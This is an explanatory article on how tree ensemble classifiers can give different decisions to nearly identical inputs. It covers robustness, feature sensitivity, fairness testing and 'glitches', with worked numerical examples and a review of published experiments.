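# Inconsistent decisions of tree ensemble classifiers on nearly identical inputs, and how to detect them

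## How a tree ensemble decides, and why its output jumps

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that adds or averages the outputs of many decision trees. The two best-known kinds, gradient-boosted trees and random forests, are both common for tabular data, which has one row per person or event and one column, or feature, per attribute. Each tree compares features with fixed thresholds, so the model's output changes in steps, and two nearly identical inputs on either side of a step can get opposite decisions. *Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, by Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, gives an invented example of two loan applicants, both men aged 25, who differ only in their spending. The model approves the one who spends 55,000 and refuses the one who spends 50,000, with high confidence both times.

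Tree ensembles inform decisions that matter to people. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes them as routine in many applications, especially in finance, because they make tabular data easy to model. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) lists uses including predicting whether a disease will recur, custody decisions in criminal justice and credit risk. Some jumps in a tree ensemble's output are harmless or even intended, but others are faults. Researchers in formal verification, which proves or refutes properties of software and similar systems, have developed ways to find these faults, rule them out or count them.

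### From guards to a decision

Each internal node of a decision tree holds a guard, which compares one feature with a threshold, for example f1 < 10. Evaluation starts at the root, takes one branch if the guard is true and the other if it is false, and goes on until it reaches a leaf. The leaf holds a number, the leaf value. In an additive ensemble every tree processes the same input separately, and the model sums the leaf values it reaches:

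c(x) = T1(x) + T2(x) + … + Tm(x)

This sum is the raw output. For a yes/no decision, common training methods pass it through the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), which gives a number between 0 and 1 that users read as the probability of class 1. The decision is class 1 if that number is at least 0.5 and class 0 otherwise. Since σ(0) = 0.5 and σ is increasing, the decision is class 1 exactly when the raw output is at least zero.

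The sigmoid is steep near zero and almost flat far from it. An increase in raw output from −1.1 to 0.7 raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.67, while an equal increase from 8.3 to 10.1 raises it by about 0.0002.

*Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy model that recommends television shows using two trees and three features, f1, f2 and f3, each between 0 and 30. The first tree tests f1 < 10 at its root. If true, it tests f2 < 5 and ends in a leaf value of 0.1 (true) or 1.1 (false). If false, it tests f3 < 10, but what follows doesn't use that branch. The second tree tests f2 < 3 at its root. If true, it tests f3 < 15 and ends in −1.2 (true) or 0.6 (false). If false, it tests f1 < 7 and ends in 10 (true) or −10 (false).

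For the input (6, 2, 14), the first tree gives 0.1, because 6 is below 10 and 2 is below 5. The second gives −1.2, because 2 is below 3 and 14 is below 15. The raw output is the sum, −1.1, so the class is 0. If f3 rises to 17, the first tree still gives 0.1, because the input's path through it has no guard on f3. In the second tree, 17 is not below 15, so the leaf value becomes 0.6. The raw output is then 0.7, and the class is 1.

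For (6, 4, 14), the first tree again gives 0.1, because the second value, 4, is below 5. In the second tree, 4 is not below 3, so the next guard is f1 < 7. This is true for f1 = 6, and the leaf value is 10. If f1 were 8, the guard would be false and the leaf value would be −10.

| Input (f1, f2, f3) | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Raw output | Probability of class 1 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 2, 14) | 0.1 | −1.2 | −1.1 | 0.25 | 0 |
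| (6, 2, 17) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 1 |
| (6, 4, 14) | 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 | 0.99996 | 1 |
| (8, 4, 14) | 0.1 | −10 | −9.9 | 0.00005 | 0 |

In both pairs, changing one feature flips the class. Ahmad and colleagues consider the second flip more interesting because it turns an almost sure yes into an almost sure no, which can do more harm than a flip between two unsure predictions. Moving f1 from 6.999 to 7 has exactly the same effect as moving it from 6 to 8, so the distance does not determine the size of the swing. When f2 is 2 instead of 4, moving f1 across 7 has no effect, because the second tree then takes the branch that tests f3. Whether a threshold matters, and how much, depends on the values of the other features, so a list of guards is not enough to identify the dangerous thresholds.

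### How training sets thresholds and leaf values

Boosting adds trees one at a time. *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, a tutorial for the popular boosting library XGBoost, describes how each step keeps the existing trees fixed and adds the one that most reduces the remaining error on the training data. If the error is the squared difference between prediction and truth, the new tree fits the residuals, the amounts by which the current sum misses. For other measures of error, XGBoost uses the first and second derivatives of the error at each training point. For a tree of a given shape, the best value for a leaf is −G / (H + λ), where G and H are the sums of the first and second derivatives, respectively, over the training points in the leaf, and λ is a penalty that shrinks leaf values. With squared error and no penalty, this is the average residual of the points in the leaf.

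To choose a guard, the algorithm sorts the training points by a feature, scans them from left to right and keeps the cut with the largest gain. The gain depends on the same sums G and H on each side of the cut, but not on how far apart the points are, so a cut between 6.9 and 7.1 can separate two very different leaf values as easily as a cut between 1 and 20.

A random forest grows its trees independently. The algorithm trains each tree on its own sample, drawn with replacement from the training set, and usually chooses the feature for each guard from a random subset. The trees therefore make different errors, and averaging their outputs cancels some of the errors. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library, forests typically use deep trees and boosting typically uses shallow ones.

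In Breiman's original random forests (2001), each tree votes for a class, while scikit-learn averages the trees' probabilities. An average is a sum divided by the number of trees, so a forest that averages is also an additive ensemble, and in this respect what holds for boosted trees holds for it too. Ahmad and colleagues expect their results to extend to voting forests but have not worked this out.

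### Cells

The thresholds of all the trees together cut the input space into a grid of boxes, which Vidal and colleagues call cells. Each cell lies between neighbouring thresholds on every feature. Each guard gives the same answer for all inputs in a cell, so each tree ends in the same leaf and the raw output stays constant. The output can change only at the borders between cells. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* that the output of a feed-forward neural network, by contrast, is continuous, though it may be steep.

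A feature with k different thresholds has k + 1 intervals. These numbers multiply across features, so a model with p features has (k1 + 1) × (k2 + 1) × … × (kp + 1) cells. Naik and colleagues get the same count by counting the possible combinations of answers to the guards. Two guards on the same feature, such as f < 3 and f < 4, allow only three combinations of yes and no, because any f below 3 is also below 4. Two features with two guards each therefore give 3 × 3 = 9 combinations.

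The television model has two thresholds on each feature (7 and 10 on f1, 3 and 5 on f2, 10 and 15 on f3), which makes 27 cells. Its two trees have four leaves each, giving 16 combinations of leaves, but only 11 can occur because no input has f2 both below 3 and at least 5. Each combination that can occur corresponds to a box made up of one or more whole cells, so there are at least as many cells as boxes. Several works use these boxes instead of cells. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) calls the set of leaves that an input reaches an "output configuration", and *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) illustrates the count with a loan model whose three trees have 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations of paths.

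Real models have far more thresholds. Naik and colleagues trained ensembles of 10 to 100 trees, three to six levels deep, on ten public datasets, and the models had between 18 and 4,597 guards (threshold tests). A model with 1,000 thresholds spread evenly over ten features would have 101 intervals per feature, and therefore 101^10 cells, or about 10^20.

No training set comes close to filling such a grid, since a million points can occupy at most a million cells. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*, counted boxes of leaf combinations, which are coarser than the grid's cells, in random forests on several small datasets. The number of boxes that some input could reach grew exponentially with the number of trees and passed a million after a handful of trees. The number of boxes containing data also came close to its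 maximum, the number of data points, after a handful of trees, so nearly every occupied box held a single point.

Most cells therefore hold no training data. The output in an empty cell is a sum of leaf values that the algorithm fitted to points in other cells. Sometimes a cell with data shares the same combination of leaves, and so the same sum. But in a large forest, most combinations that can occur hold no data either, so training never tested their outputs. These outputs can still be right, since the model is meant to predict for new combinations of features, but a small change to an input can move it from a region with plenty of training data to one where the output is close to accidental. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (2022) uses this to detect manipulated inputs. A small, carefully chosen change to a familiar example can produce a combination of leaves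 far from any in the training data, and the method flags inputs whose combination is unusual.

### Which jumps are faults

A flip alone is not a fault, because any classifier that uses both of its classes has to switch between them somewhere. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove this for real-valued features. On the straight line between two inputs of different classes, the class must change at some point, and around that point there are inputs arbitrarily close together with different classes. The argument is not specific to trees. One of their examples is a linear classifier with a single feature that classifies all five of its training points correctly, yet flips at about 0.6946, close to a training point at 0.7.

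Sometimes a rule is meant to flip the decision. Chandra and colleagues give the example of a graduate school that accepts only students above a cut-off grade. Two applicants with almost equal grades can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, and the model is right to treat them differently. To identify which flips are anomalies, researchers have mostly used robustness and monotonicity.

A classifier is **locally robust** at an input, for a distance ε, if every input within ε of it gets the same class. The television model is locally robust at (6, 4, 14) for any distance below 1, but not for distance 1, because f1 can then reach 7. At (6.9, 4, 14), it is not robust even for distance 0.1.

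**Global robustness** requires that no two inputs within ε of each other get different classes. By Izza and Marques-Silva's argument, no classifier with real-valued features and more than one class in use can satisfy this for any ε above zero. (With categorical features, the result holds once ε is large enough to allow one feature to change value.) *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) makes the definition achievable by adding a "no decision" output, which the model must give in a strip between the classes. An ordinary yes/no ensemble has no such output. Another version of the definition requires only that the numerical outputs of inputs within ε of each other differ by no more than δ. A continuous model on a bounded range of inputs can meet this if ε is small enough, but a tree ensemble whose output jumps by more than δ between two neighbouring cells cannot,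 however small ε is.

A model is **monotonic** in a feature if raising that feature, with all others fixed, never lowers the output (or, for a decreasing relationship, never raises it). An admissions model, for example, should be monotonic in grades. If it accepts one applicant, it should also accept an otherwise equal applicant with higher grades. But many real relationships rise in one range and fall in another, so a breach of monotonicity doesn't necessarily indicate an error either. Chandra and colleagues used random sampling to find many breaches in a published classifier, and the training data supported a good number of them.

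The same team measured how poorly robustness violations indicate faults. They ran an existing verification tool on that classifier, a boosted-tree model for the public dataset ijcnn1, using about 2,200 randomly chosen test inputs. For 258 of these inputs, the tool found a point within a distance of 0.004 that the model classified differently. The team then compared each case with the labels of nearby training points. In 35 cases, the training data contained both classes within that distance, so a flip was to be expected. In 137 cases, all the nearby training points had the same label, which makes the flip suspicious. The remaining 86 cases had too few nearby training points to compare.

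On other models the proportions were very different. The training data accounted for all 784 violations in one model and none of the 461 in another. The sorting is rough because it assumes that the training labels contain no outliers and needs only two neighbours with the same label to class a violation as suspicious.

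## Feature sensitivity: when changing a few features flips the decision

A bank may want to know whether its loan model could ever give different answers to two applicants who differ only in age. Ahmad and colleagues express such questions as a formal property. For a set F of one or more features, a classifier is **F-sensitive** if two inputs can agree on every feature outside F and still get different classes. Finding one such pair proves that the classifier is F-sensitive, but proving that it isn't requires ruling out every such pair in the input space.

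If a model is not F-sensitive, the features in F never affect its decision. If F contains all the features, no feature has to stay fixed, so any model that can predict both classes is F-sensitive.

A sensitive pair for one set of features is also a sensitive pair for any larger set that contains it. Under this basic definition, if every combination of feature values is a valid input, a model that is sensitive to a set of features is also sensitive to at least one feature in that set on its own. Suppose x and x′ differ only in age and income and get different classes. If we change the age first and then the income, the class must change in at least one of these steps, so the model is sensitive to age alone or to income alone. It is therefore enough to check features one at a time.

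### Requiring a gap

Two inputs whose probabilities of class 1 are 0.51 and 0.49 get different classes, although the model is unsure about both. To exclude such cases, Ahmad and colleagues add a parameter p between 0 and 0.5. A model is **(p, F)-sensitive** if there are two inputs that differ only in features from F, and the model gives one a probability of class 1 of at least 0.5 + p and the other at most 0.5 − p. Their main experiments use p = 0.15, so one probability must be at least 0.65 and the other at most 0.35.

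Verification tools work with sums of leaf values, so they need this condition in terms of raw output. Let δ be the raw output at which the sigmoid function equals 0.5 + p:

1 / (1 + e^(−δ)) = 0.5 + p

e^(−δ) = (0.5 − p) / (0.5 + p)

δ = log((0.5 + p) / (0.5 − p))

The logarithm is natural. A probability of 0.5 − p corresponds to −δ because the sigmoid is symmetric, so one raw output must be at least δ and the other at most −δ. For p = 0.15, δ is log(0.65 / 0.35), or about 0.62. For p = 0.45, it is about 2.94. The milder flip in the television model, from −1.1 to 0.7, meets this condition at p = 0.15 but not at p = 0.2, where δ is 0.85.

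With a gap, checking features one at a time is no longer enough. For example, suppose a model has two trees, each with a single guard on a different feature and an output of either −0.4 or 0.4. The possible raw outputs of the model are −0.8, 0 and 0.8. At p = 0.15, the model is sensitive to the two features together, because changing both can move the output from −0.8 to 0.8. It isn't sensitive to either feature alone, because changing only one always moves the output to or from 0, which is inside the gap.

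### More than two classes

*Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to models with several classes. Each class c in such a model has its own trees and raw output, s_c. Softmax turns these outputs into probabilities by dividing each e^(s_c) by the sum of these exponentials over all classes.

The user picks two classes, a and b, and a factor g. The model is sensitive if there are two inputs that agree outside F and meet two conditions. For one input, the probability of a must be at least g times that of every other class. For the other input, the same must hold for b. The softmax denominator is the same for all classes, so it cancels out, and the condition for a becomes

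s_a ≥ s_c + log g for every other class c.

The factor g must be above 1 to guarantee a clear winner. With g = 2, the winning class must lead by about 0.69 in raw output. With only two classes, this is the same condition as before, with g = (0.5 + p) / (0.5 − p), so p = 0.15 corresponds to g ≈ 1.86. With more classes, a large lead doesn't always mean high confidence. In a ten-class model, a class with a probability of about 18% satisfies g = 2 if the other nine have about 9% each.

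### How far the chosen features may move

These definitions all let the features in F change by any amount, so two inputs count as "nearly identical" if they match in all other features. For example, Varshney and colleagues found a sensitive pair in a model for Adult, a public dataset of personal data such as age, education and occupation. The two people are 33 and 46 years old and match in every other feature.

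For numerical features, limiting the distance between the two values would make no difference to the basic definition. If the class differs between ages 33 and 46, it changes at some threshold in between, and two ages just on either side of that threshold also form a sensitive pair. If the definition also requires a gap between the raw outputs, a distance limit can matter, because the output may rise from −δ to δ over several thresholds without any single step being large enough.

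Naik and colleagues limit the distance between the two inputs. They measure it by counting the guards on the chosen features that are true for one input and false for the other, and their main experiments allow only one such guard. The distance therefore counts thresholds rather than years or dollars. For example, if a model has the guards age < 30, age < 31 and age < 60, ages 30 and 59 differ on one guard, while ages 29 and 31 differ on two.

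Naik and colleagues also replace the change of class with a difference in raw output of more than G, which they usually set to 2. This selects different pairs. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.40 correspond to raw outputs about 5 apart, so they count here, but they fail the test of Ahmad and colleagues at p = 0.15 because 0.40 is above 0.35. Raw outputs of 6 and 9 also count, although both mean class 1 with near certainty. That difference could matter if the output sets a price or a credit limit, but it doesn't change a yes/no decision.

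### How sensitivity differs from robustness

Local robustness concerns whether a model's decision stays the same when any or all features of a given input change slightly. A model can be locally robust at every test input and still have a sensitive pair elsewhere. Its decision can also flip when income changes slightly near some input, even if the model is insensitive to age. Varshney and colleagues point out that knowing one of the inputs allows many shortcuts in the search. But a search for sensitive pairs has to find both inputs, including the feature values they share outside F.

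Global robustness, like insensitivity to a particular feature, covers the whole input space. As explained above, ordinary classifiers with real-valued features cannot be globally robust, but they can be insensitive to a particular feature. For example, a model whose trees never test a feature is insensitive to it.

| What the search looks for | Starting point | What may differ between the inputs | Required difference in output |
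|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of local robustness | One given input | All features, within a distance ε | Different classes |
| Breach of global robustness | None | All features, within a distance ε | Different classes |
| F-sensitivity (Ahmad and colleagues) | None | Features in F, by any amount | Different classes |
| (p, F)-sensitivity (Ahmad and colleagues) | None | Features in F, by any amount | Probabilities of at least 0.5 + p and at most 0.5 − p |
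| Multiclass sensitivity (Varshney and colleagues) | None | Features in F, by any amount | Two chosen classes, each ahead by a factor g |
| Sensitivity with a distance limit (Naik and colleagues) | None | Features in F, up to a set number of guard answers | Raw outputs more than G apart |

### Sensitivity as a test of fairness

If F contains a protected attribute such as race or sex, a sensitive pair describes two people who get different decisions only because of that attribute. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, call this causal discrimination and define it for software in general. They show why comparing groups is not enough with an invented loan program that lends to a random 30% of "purple" applicants and to the 30% of "green" applicants with the most savings. Both groups have the same approval rate, but savings affect the decision only for green applicants. Comparing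 applicants who are identical except for race can reveal this.

Galhotra and colleagues search for such cases by running the software on generated inputs. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) points out that such testing can find discrimination but cannot prove its absence. It applies the same property to tree ensembles and identifies parts of the input space that are guaranteed to be free of causal discrimination.

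In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) propose the broader principle of individual fairness, that people who are similar with respect to a task should be treated similarly. It requires a task-specific measure of the distance d(x, y) between any two people. In one version, for a yes/no decision that may be randomized, the probabilities of a yes for x and y may differ by at most d(x, y). Two applicants at distance 0.1 could have approval chances of 0.70 and 0.62, but not 0.70 and 0.50.

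If the measure assigns a distance of zero to two people who differ only in F, their chances must be equal, and any F-sensitive model breaks the rule. The rule also covers other pairs, such as people with slightly different incomes. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) accordingly describes individual fairness as a generalisation of causal discrimination.

Dwork and colleagues consider justifying a particular distance measure one of the hardest parts of their approach. Feature sensitivity avoids this problem, since the user only has to choose the feature set F, but it captures less of what people mean by fairness. Ahmad and colleagues caution that theirs is only one of many competing definitions of fairness, which is partly why they call the property sensitivity.

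### Correlated features

A model that never tests race cannot be sensitive to it, but it can still disadvantage people of a particular race through other features. Dwork and colleagues call the strategy of ignoring protected attributes "fairness through blindness" and argue that it fails when other data reveal the same information. One of their examples is redlining, the practice of denying financial services to certain neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of colour. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) also calls this strategy too permissive, because features such as zip codes can correlate strongly with ethnicity.

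Galhotra and colleagues proved that if every possible input counts equally, the share of inputs for which changing race can flip the decision is at least as large as the difference in approval rates between races. A model that is insensitive to race therefore approves all races at the same rate across all possible inputs. But real applicants are not spread evenly across the possible inputs. If older people have higher incomes and larger savings on average, a model that uses only income and savings will approve them at a higher rate, even though it is insensitive to age.

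One response is to add the correlated features to F, for example by testing race and zip code together. This makes the test stricter, but it also flags decisions that depend on zip code for an acceptable reason, such as flood risk in home insurance.

Holding the other features fixed can also produce odd comparisons. In another pair from the Adult model, Varshney and colleagues changed a person's sex from male to female but left "relationship" as "Husband". The prediction flipped, but this may reflect how the model handles an unusual record more than how it treats women. Counterfactual fairness, which *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* also describes, instead compares a person with who they would have been if the protected attribute had been different, using a causal model to work out which other features would have changed.

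In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise a more basic objection, arguing that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. If they are right, sex is not a separate trait that could change on its own, and a causal model that separates it from its effects is wrong. A sensitive pair still proves that the model uses the recorded attribute directly, but the absence of such pairs is weak evidence of fairness.

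### How common the flips are

A single sensitive pair shows that a flip is possible, but not how often flips occur. Ahmad and colleagues checked individual features in eight boosted-tree models. In the models for the public datasets ijcnn1, Higgs and Cod-RNA, every feature they checked was sensitive. In two models for breast cancer data, 18% and 36% of the checked features were sensitive. A yes-or-no test cannot rank features that are all sensitive, and it gives the same result whether flips occur in a few cells or in half the input space.

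Galhotra and colleagues use a score, the share of possible inputs for which some change to the features in a set F flips the decision. They tested 20 versions of financial decision software, 12 of which came from research on avoiding discrimination. Some of these 12 still discriminated often, for up to 98% of the inputs in part of the input space. Naik and colleagues count the affected cells of a tree ensemble, and suggest that a regulator could require a model to be sensitive on, for example, at most 1% of its input space. Neither share measures how many of a bank's actual customers are affected, because all possible inputs or cells count equally, however rare they are in practice. Galhotra and colleagues define a separate score for a chosen population.

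### Features that should matter

A loan model should take income into account, so a sensitive pair for income does not indicate a fault. Galhotra and colleagues make a similar point about software that identifies pictures of cats, which has to discriminate between cats and dogs. A user who expects this can leave that characteristic out of the test.

But if the bank leaves income out of the test, it will miss faults in how the model uses income. If two applicants differ only in income, it would be suspicious for the model to approve the one with the lower income and refuse the other. Feature sensitivity does not distinguish this from the reverse, where the applicant with the higher income is approved. Comparing only two inputs also cannot show whether the decision changes at a single cut-off or flips and soon flips back.

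## Glitches: decisions that flip and flip back within a small range

Comparing three inputs instead of two can show whether a decision flips back. Suppose three applicants differ only in their grades, and an admissions model rejects the one with 8.60, accepts the one with 8.65 and rejects the one with 8.70. No single cut-off explains these decisions. Chandra and colleagues call this pattern a glitch, and argue that it is a more reliable sign of a fault than a breach of local robustness or monotonicity.

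### The definition

A glitch consists of three inputs that agree on every feature except one. Let v1 < v2 < v3 be their values on that feature, and let c1, c2 and c3 be the model's outputs for them. The outputs must form either a hill, with c2 above both c1 and c3, or a canyon, with c2 below both. The changes must also be steep. For a positive number α that the user chooses, the three inputs are an **α-glitch** if

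min(|c2 − c1|, |c3 − c2|) ≥ α × (v3 − v1)

The **magnitude** of the glitch is the left side of the inequality divided by v3 − v1, which is the largest α for which the three inputs satisfy the inequality. Because the formula uses the smaller of the two jumps, a large rise followed by a slight dip has a low magnitude.

This definition does not involve classes. In the television model, if f1 is 8 and f3 is 17, then values of 2, 4 and 6 for f2 give raw outputs of 0.7, −9.9 and −8.9. These form a canyon, but the class changes only once, from 1 to 0. The program that Chandra and colleagues wrote to search for glitches therefore also requires that the outer two inputs get the same class and the middle input get the other one.

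### A worked example

For example, a model might admit students based only on their grade, using two trees with one guard each. Tree A outputs −1 for grades up to 8.60 and +1 for higher grades. Tree B outputs 0 for grades up to 8.68 and −1.5 for higher grades.

| Grade | Tree A | Tree B | Raw output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 8.60 | −1 | 0 | −1 | Reject |
| Above 8.60, up to 8.68 | +1 | 0 | +1 | Accept |
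| Above 8.68 | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | Reject |

Each tree is monotonic in the grade, since A only rises and B only falls, but their sum both rises and falls. Inspecting the trees one by one would therefore not reveal the glitch, although it might raise the question of why a higher grade should lower the score in tree B.

The output jumps by 2 at 8.60 and by 1.5 at 8.68, so the smaller jump is 1.5. The outer inputs can be 8.60 and any grade just above 8.68, so the distance between them can be barely more than 0.08 and the magnitude can get arbitrarily close to 1.5 / 0.08 = 18.75. If the school records grades to two decimals, the next grade above 8.68 is 8.69, and the magnitude is 1.5 / 0.09, or about 16.7. Outer grades of 8.50 and 8.80 give the same outputs but a magnitude of 5.

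### Monotonic and smooth models

A model that is monotonic in a feature has no glitches in that feature. If the output never falls as the feature rises, then c1 ≤ c2 ≤ c3. A hill requires c2 > c3 and a canyon requires c2 < c1, so neither can occur. The reverse argument covers an output that never rises.

A model can have no glitches in a feature without being monotonic in it. For example, predicted electricity use might rise with temperature in homes with air conditioning and fall with temperature in homes that have only electric heating. This model is not monotonic in temperature, but it has no glitch there because the prediction for any one home moves in a single direction as temperature changes. A glitch requires both a rise and a fall while all the other features stay the same.

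Any rise and fall of this kind, however gradual, is a glitch if α is small enough, so the choice of α matters a great deal. In many of their searches, Chandra and colleagues set α to 0.001 after rescaling every numerical feature to between 0 and 1. With these settings, a rise and fall across a feature's whole range is steep enough if its smaller jump is at least 0.001. In those searches, the condition on classes excludes far more than the steepness condition.

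For smooth models there is also an upper limit on the magnitude. A function has a Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. Then

|c2 − c1| ≤ L × (v2 − v1) and |c3 − c2| ≤ L × (v3 − v2)

The two jumps add up to at most L × (v3 − v1), so the smaller one is at most half of that. Dividing by v3 − v1 gives a magnitude of at most L/2. A tent-shaped function that rises and then falls at rate L reaches this limit.

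The limit does not constrain tree ensembles, because their outputs jump at thresholds and so no finite L exists. Each glitch still has a finite magnitude, because two thresholds must lie between its outer inputs, which are therefore at least as far apart as those thresholds. So the magnitude of any glitch in a feature is less than J / w, where J is the largest difference between any two outputs of the model and w is the smallest distance between two thresholds on that feature. Training does not keep thresholds apart, so w can be tiny and J / w very large.

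### One tree can be enough

A single tree can produce a glitch, although Chandra and colleagues state that a glitch requires thresholds from two distinct trees. For example, a tree's root can test whether the grade is at most 8.60 and give −1 if it is. If it isn't, a second guard tests whether the grade is at most 8.68, and the tree gives +1 if it is and −0.5 if it isn't. This tree gives the same outputs as A and B together, so it has the same glitch.

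The proof supports a slightly weaker statement. If no threshold on the feature lies between v1 and v2, both inputs are in the same cell, so c1 = c2 and there is no jump. At least one threshold must therefore separate v1 from v2, and likewise another must separate v2 from v3. The proof does not require these thresholds to be in different trees.

The original statement holds if no path from root to leaf tests the feature more than once, as in an ensemble of trees with a single guard each. Each tree then changes its output at most once as the feature rises, so the ensemble's output can both rise and fall only if at least two trees change theirs. The mistake matters when searching for glitches by pairing thresholds from different trees, because that search would miss glitches inside one tree. The other results of Chandra and colleagues still hold because they rely only on the thresholds being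 distinct.

### Units

The magnitude depends on the feature's units. On a 100-point scale, the two thresholds in the admissions example would be 0.8 points apart instead of 0.08, and the magnitude would be 1.875 instead of 18.75. On a scale from 0 to 1, the magnitude would be 187.5.

Chandra and colleagues scale all features from 0 to 1, which makes the numbers formally comparable. But the result depends on the lowest and highest values the scale has to cover. A single applicant with an income far higher than the rest pushes everyone else's scaled incomes closer together, which raises the magnitude of every glitch in income.

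Switching a feature from a linear to a logarithmic scale can change which of two glitches is steeper. Suppose one glitch lies between incomes of 20,000 and 21,000 and another between 200,000 and 205,000, with equal jumps in output. Measured in dollars, the glitch at the lower incomes is five times as steep. On a logarithmic scale, which treats equal percentage changes as equal distances, the glitch at the higher incomes is about twice as steep. The right scale depends on what counts as a small difference in income, which can't be determined from the model.

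One alternative is to count thresholds, as Naik and colleagues do for sensitive pairs. The count has no units, but it does not reflect how far apart the thresholds are.

A yes/no feature cannot have glitches, because it has only two values and a glitch needs three. This excludes sex when a dataset records it as 0 or 1, and categories that a developer has split into one yes/no column each. If a model instead receives occupations as numbers from 1 to 14, the trees treat the numbers as ordered, and a glitch may reflect only the arbitrary numbering. Feature sensitivity avoids both problems because it compares just two values and doesn't need them to be ordered.

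### Changes in several features at once

A glitch involves only one feature, so the definition excludes decisions that flip and flip back only when several features change together. Suppose tree B in the admissions example tests an entrance exam score instead of the grade, with the same threshold and leaf values. An applicant with 8.60 on both is rejected, one with 8.65 on both is accepted, and one with 8.70 on both is rejected again. This is not a glitch, because changing only the grade or only the exam score crosses a single threshold and so can change the decision at most once.

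Extending the definition to changes in more than one feature would also include many harmless cases. A credit score should normally rise with income and fall with debt. Along a series of applicants with gradually more of both, the score can easily rise, fall and rise again as one or the other has the larger effect, and each change may be justified. A double flip is more suspicious when only one feature changes, because there is no such trade-off.

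Restricting the search to one feature is a problem when features depend on one another, as the radius, perimeter and area of a cell nucleus do. The search then produces odd comparisons, as with sensitive pairs, and it cannot follow the changes that occur in practice, where these features change together.

### A case from breast cancer diagnosis

Chandra and colleagues' most detailed example is a model for diagnosing breast cancer. Its feature names match those in a widely used public dataset. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic)* (1995) describes this dataset as 569 cases with 30 features each, computed from images of cells drawn from the breast with a fine needle. One feature, mean concave points, reflects the number of indentations in the outlines of the cell nuclei.

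With the other features fixed, the model gives these outputs:

| Mean concave points | Probability of class 1 | Raw output (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05069 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.05259 | 0.29 | −0.87 |
| 0.0539 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The decision flips and flips back over a distance of 0.00321. According to scikit-learn's *Toy datasets*, this feature ranges from 0 to 0.201 in the data, so the glitch spans 1.6% of that range. Dividing the smaller jump in raw output, about 1.78, by the distance gives a magnitude of about 555 in the original units, or 112 when the feature is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Chandra and colleagues report that three oncologists called the pattern an anomaly.

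However, the input contains impossible values for radius, area and symmetry. Its standard error for the radius is −0.6, and a standard error cannot be negative. For each measurement, the dataset includes the mean and a "worst" value, which scikit-learn defines as the mean of the three largest values in the image, so the worst value cannot be below the mean. In this input, the mean area is 698.8 but the worst area is 653.59, and the mean symmetry is 0.2 but the worst symmetry is 0.19885.

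The negative standard error is probably easy to repair. Training normally places thresholds between values that occur in the data, and the lowest standard error in the data is 0.112. Replacing −0.6 with 0.112 would then cross no threshold and leave all three outputs unchanged. Area and symmetry may be harder to repair, because raising the worst value or lowering the mean could cross a threshold and remove the glitch. The oncologists' verdict is good evidence that the model behaves oddly at this point of the input space, but not that any patient could have these values.

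### Glitches compared with other warning signs

Chandra and colleagues also compared glitches with violations of local robustness. They used two models for each of five datasets, one of which was trained to resist small changes to its input (the "robust" model). For every model, they drew 100 test inputs per feature and searched within a distance ε of each input for a robustness violation and for a glitch.

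As in the ijcnn1 case described earlier, they used the labels of nearby training points to sort the violations into anticipated (both classes nearby), unanticipated (only one class nearby) and inconclusive (too few points nearby). In a separate test, they sampled 10,000 random inputs per model and checked for breaches of monotonicity.

| Model | ε | Anticipated violations | Unanticipated violations | Inconclusive violations | Glitches | Random inputs with a monotonicity breach |
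|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, robust | 0.278 | 190 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 5.0% |
| Breast cancer, ordinary | 0.067 | 104 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 15.8% |
| Diabetes, robust | 0.036 | 389 | 2 | 1 | 23 | 22.4% |
| Diabetes, ordinary | 0.004 | 349 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 35.5% |
| ijcnn1, robust | 0.004 | 35 | 137 | 86 | 34 | 9.4% |
| ijcnn1, ordinary | 0.004 | 133 | 217 | 46 | 31 | 9.8% |
| Webspam, robust | 0.004 | 0 | 333 | 128 | 0 | 14.9% |
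| Webspam, ordinary | 0.004 | 10 | 96 | 19 | 72 | 6.4% |
| "Binary", robust | 0.004 | 784 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2% |
| "Binary", ordinary | 0.004 | 2,341 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0.6% |

The ten models had 5,440 robustness violations, 80% of which were anticipated, and only 177 glitches. Chandra and colleagues conclude that checking robustness would greatly overstate the number of anomalies. That is true of the total, but more than half of the anticipated violations come from a single model, and in all four models for ijcnn1 and webspam, most violations were unanticipated.

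Glitches are a better sign of faults than violations only if a larger share of them are real anomalies, and their rarity does not show that. Chandra and colleagues sorted the violations into anticipated and unanticipated ones but did not do the same for the glitches. For the robust ijcnn1 model, anywhere from none to all of the 34 glitches could therefore lie near the 35 test inputs with anticipated violations. No other team seems to have repeated the comparison or supplied the missing figures.

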